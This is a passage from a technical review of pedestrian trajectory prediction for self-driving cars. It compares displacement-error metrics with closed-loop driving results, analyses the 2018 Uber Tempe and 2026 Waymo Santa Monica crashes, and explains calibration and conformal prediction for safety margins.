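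The totals can also be used to calculate the correlation between ADE and driving performance, where −1 would be a perfect link between lower error and better driving. For recorded ADE, the correlation was about 0 with the RVO planner and +0.65 with DESPOT. For closed-loop ADE, the correlations were about −0.77 and −0.51. With eight predictors, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The closed-loop result is therefore fairly convincing for RVO, the simple planner, but only suggestive for DESPOT, the more sophisticated one.

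Another practical drawback of closed-loop ADE is that developers can measure it only by running the car in a simulator, where they can count collisions directly.

### A slow predictor can cancel out its own accuracy

In a second experiment, Tran and colleagues limited DESPOT's computing time. The simulator ran in real time at 30 Hz. Slowing it to 3 Hz gave DESPOT ten times as long to compute, and slowing it to 1 Hz gave it thirty times as long.

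| Predictor | Time per forecast | Score at 30 Hz | Score at 3 Hz | Score at 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| Social LSTM | 14 ms | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.733 |
| HiVT | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 24 ms | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
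| Nearest neighbour | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |
| Social nearest neighbour | 248 ms | 0.530 | 0.633 | 0.677 |

In real time, constant velocity scored 0.753 and HiVT 0.616. With thirty times as much computing time, the gap shrank from 0.137 to 0.008, so almost all of HiVT's disadvantage came from its slowness. HiVT takes 24 milliseconds per forecast, and DESPOT needs many forecasts for each decision, which leaves it less time to search for a good plan. RVO needs only one forecast per step, so the time limits didn't affect it.

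Faster chips would reduce this penalty, but the complex networks might still not come out ahead, because the constant-acceleration model scored best even at 1 Hz.

These scores average three parts, each rescaled from 0 to 1: safety, efficiency (the car's average speed) and comfort (how smoothly it accelerates and brakes). If a new predictor raises efficiency by 0.3, lowers safety by 0.2 and leaves comfort unchanged, the overall score still improves by about 0.03. The safety part counts how often the car came within 1 metre of another road user, not how often it collided with one, which rarely happened with DESPOT.

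The study therefore shows that recorded ADE is a poor guide to overall driving quality, but it provides weaker evidence about whether ADE predicts collisions. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting collision rates separately from displacement error, at every half-second up to 6 seconds.

### Should a score reward variety?

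Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, propose keeping ADE for simple scenes and rewarding variety in dangerous ones. Their argument is that on a quiet road the planner needs an accurate forecast, while at a busy junction it needs to know everything that others might plausibly do. Their score is

$$\text{Score} = P_c \cdot \text{spread} - (1-P_c)\cdot\text{ADE},$$

where $P_c$ is a neural network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical. To calculate the spread, they fit a blend of bell curves to the predicted positions at each moment and measure the area that it covers.

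They ran one planner with different predictors on 9,059 nuScenes scenarios and calculated how strongly each measure correlated with driving performance, which again combined safety, comfort and efficiency. A useful measure should correlate positively with performance.

| Measure | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ADE | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| Spread alone | −0.59 | +0.61 | −0.59 |
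| Proposed mix | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

Only the mix correlates with driving performance in the expected direction for all three predictors. But the correlations are weak. The mix accounts for at most about 7% of the variation in driving performance, and less than 3% for the safety part alone.

Each correlation compares different scenes with the same predictor, whereas Tran and colleagues compared different predictors. The negative figures for low ADE therefore don't mean that accurate forecasts make a car drive worse. In a traffic jam, for example, forecasting is easy because nobody moves much, and the car scores badly on efficiency because it can't move either. The results fit this explanation, since low ADE went with lower efficiency in all three columns and had almost no correlation with collisions.

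The mix has a similar weakness. Because spread and ADE are never negative, the score rises with $P_c$ whatever the predictor does, so it partly reflects the scene. For MTR and Wayformer, low ADE and spread each correlate negatively with driving performance. No fixed mix of the two could correlate positively, so the positive correlation must come from how $P_c$ varies between scenes.

Rewarding spread can also reward uninformative forecasts. In a scene with $P_c = 0.9$, for example, a predictor with an ADE of 0.5 metres that spreads its forecasts by about half a metre in each direction (a spread of 0.25) scores 0.18. A predictor with an ADE of 3 metres that spreads its forecasts by 3 metres in each direction (a spread of 9) scores 7.8, although those forecasts indicate little more than that the pedestrian will be somewhere nearby. A planner that relied on them would stop for almost every pedestrian.

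Da and colleagues suggest capping the spread at the farthest distance a road user could reach. This would stop the score from growing without limit, but a forecast that fills the whole permitted area would still have the highest spread. Negative log-likelihood handles this problem better, because a forecast gets credit for a second possible path only if people sometimes take it.

### Tests with pedestrians

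Neither Tran's group nor Da's group reports separate results for pedestrians. *Pedestrian Motion Prediction Evaluation for Urban Autonomous Driving* tests pedestrian predictors inside a small version of the Autoware driving software. The researchers, led by Dmytro Zabolotnii at the University of Tartu, replayed 4 hours and 15 minutes of sensor data that a self-driving Lexus had recorded in the centre of Tartu, Estonia. The software had to detect and track the pedestrians itself, and the predictor had to finish within 0.4 seconds on a laptop.

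With one forecast per pedestrian, none of the four learned models beat constant velocity, which had an ADE of 1.61 metres. The learned models ranged from 1.75 to 2.59 metres. On the best of five paths, a graph-based model called GATraj came first with 1.13 metres. MUSE-VAE, the only model that used a map, came last and couldn't produce ten paths within the time limit.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the learned models. The researchers used versions trained on ETH/UCY or the Stanford Drone Dataset, because the tracks from Tartu contained too many errors for training. Still, a developer who installed one of these published models without retraining it would face the same problem.

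The researchers call their measure "dynamic" ADE, following Tran and colleagues, but they replayed recordings, so the car's decisions couldn't affect how anyone moved. The test captures detection errors and computing limits but not the dynamics gap, and it doesn't measure how the car drives.

In *HABIT*, Ramesh, Azer and Flohr (2025) did measure driving. They added 4,730 real human movements, taken from motion-capture recordings and videos, to the CARLA driving simulator, then tested three end-to-end driving systems that had caused few or no collisions on CARLA's standard test. In the new test, the systems had between 5.2 and 7.4 collisions per kilometre. Two of them, InterFuser and TransFuser, also output forecasts that the researchers could score.

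| System | Pedestrians | ADE | Collisions per km | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | All types of movement | 1.64 | 5.24 | 33% |
| TransFuser | All types of movement | 1.87 | 7.43 | 12% |
| InterFuser | Nobody crosses | 1.84 | 0.16 | 64% |
| InterFuser | Everyone crosses from the left | 2.19 | 8.35 | 9% |

When no pedestrians crossed, InterFuser's forecasts were worse than in the full test, yet it had 33 times fewer collisions. The drop in collisions is partly to be expected, since a car is unlikely to hit people who stay on the pavement. But the result shows that ADE can't be compared between places where pedestrians behave differently. In one case with a pedestrian standing still, InterFuser stopped for 12 seconds.

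The last row shows the effect of predicting the wrong direction. InterFuser's training data mostly contained pedestrians crossing from right to left. When pedestrians crossed from left to right, it predicted that they would move right to left and braked too late.

*Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) tests pedestrian prediction in a closed-loop simulation, where a controller uses forecasts of up to 12 pedestrians to steer a robot through a Y-shaped corridor. The robot's speed in each direction can't exceed 0.6 metres per second, so stopping distance matters far less than it does for a car.

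### When better forecasts do help

Prediction accuracy still matters. With an exact prediction of how the woman at the kerb would respond to each possible plan, a planner could avoid her whenever the car could brake in time. When Tran and colleagues gave every predictor the same planner and enough computing time, the car tended to drive better with predictors that had lower closed-loop error. Herman and colleagues' results for eight versions of a network suggest the same, although their test used recordings. In the full HABIT test, InterFuser had both the lower ADE and fewer collisions, but this is weak evidence because the two systems differ in many other ways.

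Research on the car's own planned path, rather than pedestrians' paths, suggests that lower error does not reliably show which planner is safer. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, asked people to judge whether a planner's departure from an expert driver's path created a new danger. Larger departures tended to be more dangerous within a single planner's results, but the link was weak between planners. The planner with the lowest error, 2.44 metres, added a danger in 65% of 151 difficult scenes, while the one with the highest, 2.62 metres, did so in 51%.

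*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports that the plans of a driving model called VaVAM were typically closer to the human driver's path in simulated drives that ended in a collision (1.2 metres away) than in drives that it completed (2.0 metres away).

The evidence best supports using displacement error to compare versions of the same predictor, in the same car and on the same kind of road. A new version that has a lower error and is just as fast will probably help the car drive more safely, unless the improvement is limited to pedestrians the car would never meet. ADE measured on recorded data is weak evidence for choosing between different kinds of predictor or for claiming that a car is safe. An experiment would show much more clearly how much accuracy matters if it made one predictor gradually less accurate, kept everything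 else the same and counted collisions with pedestrians.

### How realistic are simulated pedestrians?

The reliability of closed-loop results depends on how realistically the simulated pedestrians react to the car. Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, explain that CARLA's standard pedestrian walks towards a destination and makes simple movements to avoid anyone nearby. It doesn't predict where vehicles will go or decide whether it is safe to cross.

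In a simulated test of Autoware at a zebra crossing, researchers replaced the earlier pedestrian model with a model of human perception and decision-making. The car approached at 30 km/h and was 6 to 18 seconds away when the pedestrian appeared. With the human-like model, the pedestrian chose when to cross more realistically and the car braked more smoothly. Dangerous encounters happened only with certain simulated individuals at certain times, so a test that uses one standard pedestrian could miss them.

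In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated pedestrian by trial and error. It can stop, walk, run or step back. It judges distances imperfectly, reconsiders its movement every 0.3 seconds and takes about a third of a second to change it. Like real people, it hesitates more in heavy traffic and accepts shorter gaps between cars after a long wait.

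Vehicles still hit this pedestrian in 7.5% of simulated crossings, compared with 23.3% for CARLA's standard pedestrian. At the lower rate, someone who crossed four roads a day would be hit about twice a week. The rate is high partly because the researchers turned off the simulated drivers' yielding to pedestrians during training. The model also covers only one person at a marked crossing and ignores traffic lights. The researchers compared it with real people mainly by checking that its behaviour changed in the right direction, so it doesn't provide realistic collision rates.

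Unrealistic simulated pedestrians can distort a comparison of predictors in either direction. If they always get out of the way, a predictor that misses crossings will look harmless. Sun and colleagues warn that some closed-loop tests contain this bias. If the pedestrians walk into traffic without looking, cars that brake for everyone will score best.

HABIT has more of the second problem. Its pedestrians move realistically because their movements come from real people, but the approaching car can trigger a crossing, and the simulator reroutes pedestrians only around fixed obstacles, whereas a real person might stop or jump back. The 5 to 7 collisions per kilometre are therefore useful for finding faults in a driving system, but they are weak evidence of how often that system would hit someone on a real street.

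In Tran and colleagues' study, the size of the dynamics gap depends on how strongly the simulated road users react. The 77.0% and 70.3% figures could therefore be much higher or lower in real traffic, which the researchers partly acknowledge by noting that the simulator's road users still differ from real ones. The finding about computing time is more likely to hold in real traffic, because a slow predictor leaves the planner less time however pedestrians behave.

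## Which pedestrians and situations are hardest to forecast?

A trajectory predictor works from a person's past positions, so its forecasts are least reliable when those positions are little help in predicting what the person will do next. This happens when someone suddenly starts walking or turns, when they have only just come into view, or when the software keeps losing track of them.

Some of these failures start before the predictor runs. If a parked van hides someone, the detector has no positions to pass on, so the predictor can't forecast that person's path. An engineer can locate the fault by running the predictor again on the person's true positions. If the forecast is still wrong, the fault is in the predictor; otherwise it is in the detector, the tracker or the software that labels objects. Monti and colleagues' comparison of hand-corrected tracks with a tracker's output worked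 in roughly this way.

### Sudden moves and noisy positions

When a woman is waiting at the kerb, her past positions do not show that she is about to step out. Once she does, how quickly the forecast reflects her movement depends on how the software measures her speed.

Measuring over a short interval picks up a change at once, but it also magnifies small errors in the recorded positions. Suppose each position is off by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$ in the direction across the road. If the software measures velocity over the last $n$ time steps and assumes that it stays constant, the forecast $k$ steps ahead has a standard deviation of

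$$\sigma\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{k}{n}\right)^2+\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^2}.$$

The table uses a 5-centimetre error and the benchmark's 0.4-second steps. The last column shows how far the forecast falls short if the woman was standing still until 0.4 seconds ago and is now walking at 1.4 m/s.

| Velocity measured over | Noise, 1.2 s ahead | Noise, 4.8 s ahead | Shortfall after a sudden start, 1.2 s ahead |
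|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 25 cm | 88 cm | 0 |
| 1.2 s | 11 cm | 32 cm | 1.12 m |
| 2.8 s | 7 cm | 16 cm | 1.44 m |

The software estimates the pedestrian's speed at only 0.2 m/s when it uses the longest interval. The shortest interval makes the forecast right on average, but it also amplifies 5 centimetres of noise to 25 centimetres.

The trade-off is sharper in a car whose tracker updates ten times a second. If the software calculated velocity from two raw positions 0.1 seconds apart, the same 5-centimetre error would grow to 88 centimetres in a forecast only 1.2 seconds ahead. Trackers therefore smooth their estimates, so they respond slightly late when a pedestrian suddenly starts moving. A learned model may find a better compromise than this formula, but it uses the same noisy positions.

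Displacement errors are larger when a pedestrian turns than when one starts walking. If someone walking along the pavement at 1.4 m/s turns directly into the road, a constant velocity forecast is off by 2.4 metres after 1.2 seconds. If someone standing still sets off into the road at the same speed, the forecast is off by 1.7 metres. The danger is the same in both cases, because both people have moved 1.7 metres towards the car's path.

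### Short and broken tracks

Pedestrians who have just come into view are hard to forecast because a model has very little past movement to extrapolate from. Some models become much less accurate in this situation. AgentFormer's error, for example, more than doubled with one observation instead of eight. Uhlemann and colleagues also found that giving the models more than two observations brought no significant improvement. This suggests the worst period is short, since the second observation on the benchmark arrives 0.4 seconds after the first, although a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres in that time.

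A car must also estimate the pedestrian's velocity, whereas the test could supply it with each observation. With 5 centimetres of noise in each detected position and a tenth of a second between detections, the first estimate of speed would typically be off by 0.7 m/s, about half walking pace.

A track can also break after it starts. This does the most harm when the newest positions are missing, as in Giuliari and colleagues' test. In the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, the car's sensors kept detecting her, but its software repeatedly discarded her track.

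### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with no past

Herzberg was crossing North Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, away from any crosswalk, pushing a bicycle. The road was dry and had street lighting. Uber's test car was doing about 45 mph in the right-hand lane, and she was walking towards that lane from its left.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and its more technical *Vehicle Automation Report* explain what Uber's software did. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. When an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

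| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travels along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travels along the next lane |
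| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Each new label left the software without a history, so it usually forecast that the pedestrian would stay still. When a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software forecast that she would travel along the road, because vehicles and bicycles normally do so. It never forecast that she would walk across the road.

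The software also never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB notes that the design did not account for jaywalkers. A correct classification would have helped only if it had lasted, because away from a crosswalk the software could forecast a crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

The wrong forecast also produced a harmful plan. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated her as stationary and planned to steer round her to the right, the direction she was walking. At 1.2 seconds, steering round her was no longer possible, and the one-second suppression of braking began. By then the car had slowed by about 1 mph, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

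A correct forecast could have prevented the collision even with Uber's restrictions on braking. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Under these limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. With the 0.3-second delay used in earlier examples, the software would have had to act about 2.4 seconds before impact, which was more than 3 seconds after the radar had detected the pedestrian.

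Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's past positions when its classification changed. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version would have recognised her as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, forecast her crossing, and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Braking at only 2.5 m/s² from that point would have been enough to stop. Uber ran the simulation itself, and its engineers already knew the outcome of the crash. The software also contained other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the past positions contributed.

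Uber also removed the suppression period and let braking force build up four times as fast. It reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

NTSB gave the operator's inattention, not the software's forecast, as the probable cause of the crash. It found that she was looking at her phone instead of monitoring the road and the system, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's impaired crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The investigators put so much weight on the operator's attention because she was there to catch the mistakes everyone expected the software to make.

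The crash also provides some evidence about darkness, which is mainly a problem for detection. In the fleet-monitoring video from the car's forward cameras, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. The radar and lidar, which don't rely on ambient light, detected her 5.6 and 5.2 seconds before impact. At 45 mph, a car that first detected her at 2 seconds would have had about 0.7 seconds before it had to brake at 8 m/s² to stop before reaching her. NTSB cautions that the video looks darker than the street did to investigators who visited at the same hour, so this comparison probably exaggerates how hard she was to see.

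### Santa Monica, 2026: a child behind a queue of cars

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph in daylight on a dry road. The limit was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 12 metres earlier.

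Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle on the side away from the Waymo car, went around the front of that vehicle and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car hit her with its front right corner, and since she came from its left, she had almost cleared its path. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the regulator's investigation, instead describes the child running out from behind a double-parked SUV.

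According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph at contact. If it began braking about 0.3 seconds after detecting her and decelerated at about 8 m/s², it would have detected her only about 0.9 seconds and 5.4 metres before contact.

A better forecast of her path would have changed very little in that second, because the car was already braking. It could have helped to predict, before she appeared, that somebody might run out from a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time.

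To act on it, the car would only have had to stay at 15 mph for a few more metres, and it would then probably not have hit her. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and the car slowed from 17 mph to below 6 mph in the distance available. Since $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it completely from $\sqrt{253}$, or 15.9 mph. This holds however hard the car braked and however long it took to react, as long as both stayed the same and she appeared the same distance ahead.

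Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The car's impact at 6 mph involved less than a fifth of the energy. Waymo calls the model behind this estimate peer-reviewed but doesn't name it. Kusano (2023) describes one such Waymo model, based on near-crashes in which the driver was looking at the hazard, and notes that no real driver can maintain that level of attention. By such a standard, the car reacted well.

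However, the comparison covers only what happened after the girl appeared. It seems to assume a human driver at the same speed and position as the car, but a careful parent driving past that queue might have been going more slowly. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It is also examining how Waymo's cars observe speed limits around schools and what the car did after the impact.

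Both federal investigations appear to still be open. NHTSA began its preliminary evaluation, which covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, on 28 January 2026 and has announced no outcome. NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports on a separate NHTSA query, which concerns school buses, not this crash.

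### Children, older adults and wheelchair users

The forecast of the girl's path might have been worse than one for an adult even if she had been in plain view. Xu and Wang (2025) compared forecast errors for children (up to 14), adults (15 to 64) and older adults (65 and over) in *Mitigating Out-of-distribution Challenges in Connected Vehicle-Infrastructure-Pedestrian Systems for Promoting Pedestrian Safety*.

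The study tested two families of predictor, SGNet and BiTraP, which estimate where a pedestrian is heading. SGNet and BiTraP-D each output one path, while BiTraP-NP outputs 20, of which the researchers scored only the best. The data came from three sets of video filmed from moving cars: JAAD (mostly Ukraine), PIE (Toronto) and TITAN (Tokyo). Each model received half a second of a pedestrian's movement and forecast the next 1.5 seconds as a box around the person in the camera image, rather than as a position on the ground.

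The reported errors are mean squared errors, which make differences look large. The last column of the table gives the square root, which shows roughly what each difference means as a distance in the image.

| Model | Dataset | Group compared with adults | Extra squared error | Extra error as a distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiTraP-D | JAAD | Children | 23% | 11% |
| BiTraP-D | PIE | Children | 217% | 78% |
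| BiTraP-D | TITAN | Children | 25% | 12% |
| SGNet | PIE | Children | 254% | 88% |
| SGNet | PIE | Older adults | 42% | 19% |

The largest differences in error between children and adults come from very few children. Children make up 0.9% of the pedestrians in PIE, about 17 people, and only some of them were in the test data. A few very bad forecasts could produce most of the difference, because squaring the errors gives large ones extra weight, and some squared errors in PIE were close to 100,000. Tests that compared the ranking of errors instead of their mean often found no significant difference.

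The evidence for older adults is statistically stronger but less consistent. On PIE and TITAN, all three models had significantly higher errors for older adults than for other adults, with p-values below $10^{-15}$ for BiTraP-D. These p-values overstate the certainty if the test treated overlapping clips of the same person as independent. On JAAD, all three models were *more* accurate for older adults, even when retrained only on pedestrians with age labels. Xu and Wang attribute the JAAD result mostly to chance.

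Distance from the camera could also distort the results. The same half-metre error covers more pixels when a person is close to the car, so a group that tended to be closer to the camera would have higher pixel errors even if its members were no harder to forecast. Measuring errors in metres would remove this distortion.

Despite these problems, higher errors for children are plausible. BiTraP-D had its highest average error for children on all three datasets, and models have very few children to learn from. The age differences also became clearer as the forecasts reached further ahead. The study can't separate the effect of scarce data from that of the models' design. (It found similar accuracy for men and women.)

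Since the models received ready-made boxes, these differences add to any difference in detection. Xu and Wang cite two earlier studies in which detectors missed children more often than adults. A child in front of a car could face both problems, and better prediction would not fix missed detections.

The evidence on wheelchair users concerns their risk of being killed, not how accurately software forecasts their movement. Xu and Wang cite research that found pedestrians in wheelchairs 36% more likely to die than other pedestrians, but their summary leaves unclear whether this is the risk of dying once hit or the overall risk of being hit and killed. Although they planned to study disability, they report results only for age and gender. The Tempe crash is a reason to test how software classifies wheelchair users, because if Uber's software had classified one as "other", it would have forecast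 that they would stay still.

### Maps, crowds and curved roads

A model can also fail because it has learned the habits of one place, as Schöller and colleagues' networks did with walking directions.

In *Beyond ADE and FDE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) split a single model's results by situation to find its weaknesses. They ran AgentFormer on 9,041 cases from nuScenes, using 2 seconds of past movement to forecast the next 3 and scoring the best of 20 predicted paths. They ran each case with and without the road map. The runs without it represent places such as construction sites and rural roads, where a map may be missing.

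| Situation | ADE with map | ADE without map | FDE with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1.86 m | 1.98 m | 3.89 m |
| One road user | 2.07 m | 2.24 m | 4.67 m |
| 2 to 3 road users | 2.02 m | 2.16 m | 4.30 m |
| 4 to 8 road users | 1.86 m | 1.98 m | 3.88 m |
| 9 or more road users | 1.82 m | 1.98 m | 3.71 m |
| Straight road | 1.82 m | 1.95 m | 3.81 m |
| Curved road | 2.26 m | 2.43 m | 4.97 m |

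Road shape made the largest difference. With a map, ADE was 24% higher on curved roads than on straight ones. Judging from the overall averages, curved roads made up only about 4% to 7% of the cases, so even a much worse result on them would barely have changed the overall ADE. This is a good reason to report results separately for each type of situation.

Removing the map raised ADE by only 6% and FDE by 8%, although Liu and colleagues describe this as heavy dependence. They base that description on a new measure, the increase in error divided by the square root of the error without a map. Its value depends on whether error is measured in metres or feet, so the percentages are easier to interpret.

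Error mostly fell as scenes became more crowded, perhaps because traffic moves more slowly there. Crowds are still hard to forecast, though. In the dense crowds that Alia and colleagues studied, forecasts with a low ADE still showed about half the people colliding. ADE can be low because people who can barely move stay close to their predicted positions, even when the model is wrong about who goes where.

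The experiments don't support the paper's strongest claim, that a model that performs robustly under all three splits counts as validated for safety-critical driving. Liu and colleagues set no pass mark for any split, so nobody could say whether AgentFormer passed. They define 16 combinations of map, crowding and road shape but never report crowding and road shape together, so there are no results for, say, a lone road user on a bend. They also measure error on the best of 20 predicted paths, and don't report how many of the road users were pedestrians.

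Liu and colleagues describe two scenes in which the model's forecast paths ended in collisions, both at complex junctions with few other road users. They offer these scenes as proof that their method finds dangers standard metrics miss. But they also present them as examples of large errors, so anyone who checked displacement error in individual scenes, instead of the average, would have found them too.

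Splitting results this way still helps find weaknesses, and a developer could add splits for age, lighting and time since first detection. But it can't certify a predictor, because it covers only the conditions someone thought to include. AgentFormer received two seconds of past positions in every case, so a predictor could pass all three splits and still fail as Uber's did, when it lost the pedestrian's history each time her label changed.

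## What can be guaranteed when a forecast may be wrong?

No set of tests covers every situation a car will meet, so some forecasts will be wrong in ways nobody has seen before. Engineers can still protect pedestrians by leaving room for error. Statistical methods use the predictor's past errors to calculate how much room to leave. Worst-case methods ignore the forecast and calculate how far a person could physically get.

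### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Of 1,000 pedestrians to whom it gives a 30% chance of crossing, about 300 should cross. A calibrated predictor can still be uninformative. If half the people at a kerb step out, a predictor that gives each of them a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the planner no way to distinguish those who will step out from those who won't.

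Many predictors output a bell curve for each future position. A region that extends $k$ standard deviations from the centre of such a curve should contain a share

$$1 - e^{-k^2/2}$$

of the true positions: 39% for one standard deviation, 86% for two and 99% for three. To test calibration, an engineer counts how many pedestrians really ended up inside. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, did this for Social LSTM on ETH/UCY.

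| Region | Should contain | ETH scene | Average of scenes | Average after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 39% | 43% | 54% | 48% |
| 2 standard deviations | 86% | 67% | 78% | 83% |
| 3 standard deviations | 99% | 82% | 89% | 94% |

The inner region contains too many people and the outer one too few. Most forecasts are better than the predictor's own uncertainty suggests, but large errors are far more common. On average, 11% of people were outside a region that should miss 1%, and a planner that keeps clear of the outer region depends on exactly that figure. (ETH is an unusually bad case, because the networks trained on part of one small scene and overfitted.)

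The last column comes from a new training objective that penalises the gap between the observed and expected shares. Simpler methods leave the network unchanged and scale its uncertainty afterwards. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* fits one scaling factor for each forecast step on a reserved 10% of the data. *Pose and Semantic Map Based Probabilistic Forecast of Vulnerable Road Users' Trajectories* (2021) tried a single factor throughout, which cut the calibration error only from 8.6% to 6.4%.

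Calibration can also get worse in a new place. For DSTIGCN, a recent graph network, Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues measured an average gap of 11 percentage points between expected and observed shares when training and test data came from the same scene. When they withheld the test scene from training, the gap was 20 points. With their own training objective, the gaps were 6 and 15 points, respectively.

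They then sent a simulated robot through the recorded crowds, with a planner that used the forecast probabilities. On the ETH scene, the new objective nearly tripled DSTIGCN's ADE, from 1.14 to 3.25 metres, yet the robot's collision rate fell from 20% to 9%, a difference of about five collisions in 44 runs. Across all 16 combinations of predictor and scene, the collision rate fell in ten and rose in five, so better calibration probably helped, but not consistently.

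### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction works with any predictor, even the constant velocity model, as long as engineers have recorded cases that they didn't use for training. It doesn't assume that forecast errors follow a bell curve.

1. Run the predictor on $n$ recorded cases and note how far off it was each time, say 2 seconds ahead.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\delta$. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position $p = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and a miss rate of 5%, this is the 95th error.
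3. Draw a circle with that radius around each new forecast.
4. Have the planner keep the car out of the circle, with extra room for the widths of the car and the person.

The guarantee follows from ranking the new case's error together with the $n$ old errors. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places. The chance that it is no larger than the $p$-th smallest old error is therefore at least $p/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\delta$.

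A standard forecast has 12 steps, and the planner needs the pedestrian to be inside the predicted circle at every one. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) divides the permitted misses equally among the steps. For 99% coverage overall, each step may miss in $0.01/12$ of cases, or one in 1,200. At most 1% of forecasts then contain a miss, even in the worst case, where no two misses fall in the same forecast.

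This sets a minimum amount of data. The position $p$ must not exceed $n$, because otherwise the method calls for an error larger than any on record and the circle becomes infinite. That requires

$$n + 1 \ge \frac{1}{\delta} = 1{,}200,$$

so engineers need at least 1,199 cases. With exactly 1,199, the radius at each step is the largest error in the data, and a single corrupted track could set it.

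More data would be wise, because the 99% is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. For a single set of 1,199 independent cases, the chance that the true miss rate at a given step exceeds one in 1,200 is $(1-1/1200)^{1199}$, or 37%. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 5,500 cases.

They must also be separate encounters, because overlapping forecasts for one person, like those in Avineri and colleagues' test, tend to go wrong together. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) avoids such overlap by using only one moment from each of 300 drives in Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. It also measures the car's clearance from every logged road user, including those the predictor left out. However, it includes only moments when the predictor had at least one moving road user nearby to forecast,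 so a child who runs into an apparently empty street wouldn't be in the data.

Engineers can reduce the data requirement by calibrating one combined score for all the steps instead of 12 separate errors. In principle, 99 cases are then enough for 99% coverage. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) uses such a score to cover several objects and times together, and treats a missing forecast as an infinite error. Its guarantee doesn't cover objects outside the chosen set or the moments between forecast steps, and it doesn't establish that the robot can respond in time.

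Lindemann's group tested its method in the CARLA simulator, with a car crossing a junction among four pedestrians. The group used 1,500 calibration cases and allowed a collision constraint to fail in 5% of runs; it failed in one of 100. In a separate test of the circles, simulated pedestrians stayed inside at every step in 498 of 500 cases, or 99.6%, compared with the promised 95%. Dividing the allowed failure rate equally among the time steps tends to make the circles larger than necessary, because errors at neighbouring steps often occur together.

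Large circles can leave the planner without a valid plan, so in the CARLA test the researchers used the smallest of several calculated radii and penalized plans that entered a circle instead of forbidding them. Both changes weaken the formal guarantee, although the test result was good. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) instead designs the constraints so that a planner that starts with a valid plan keeps finding one.

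### The car changes what people do

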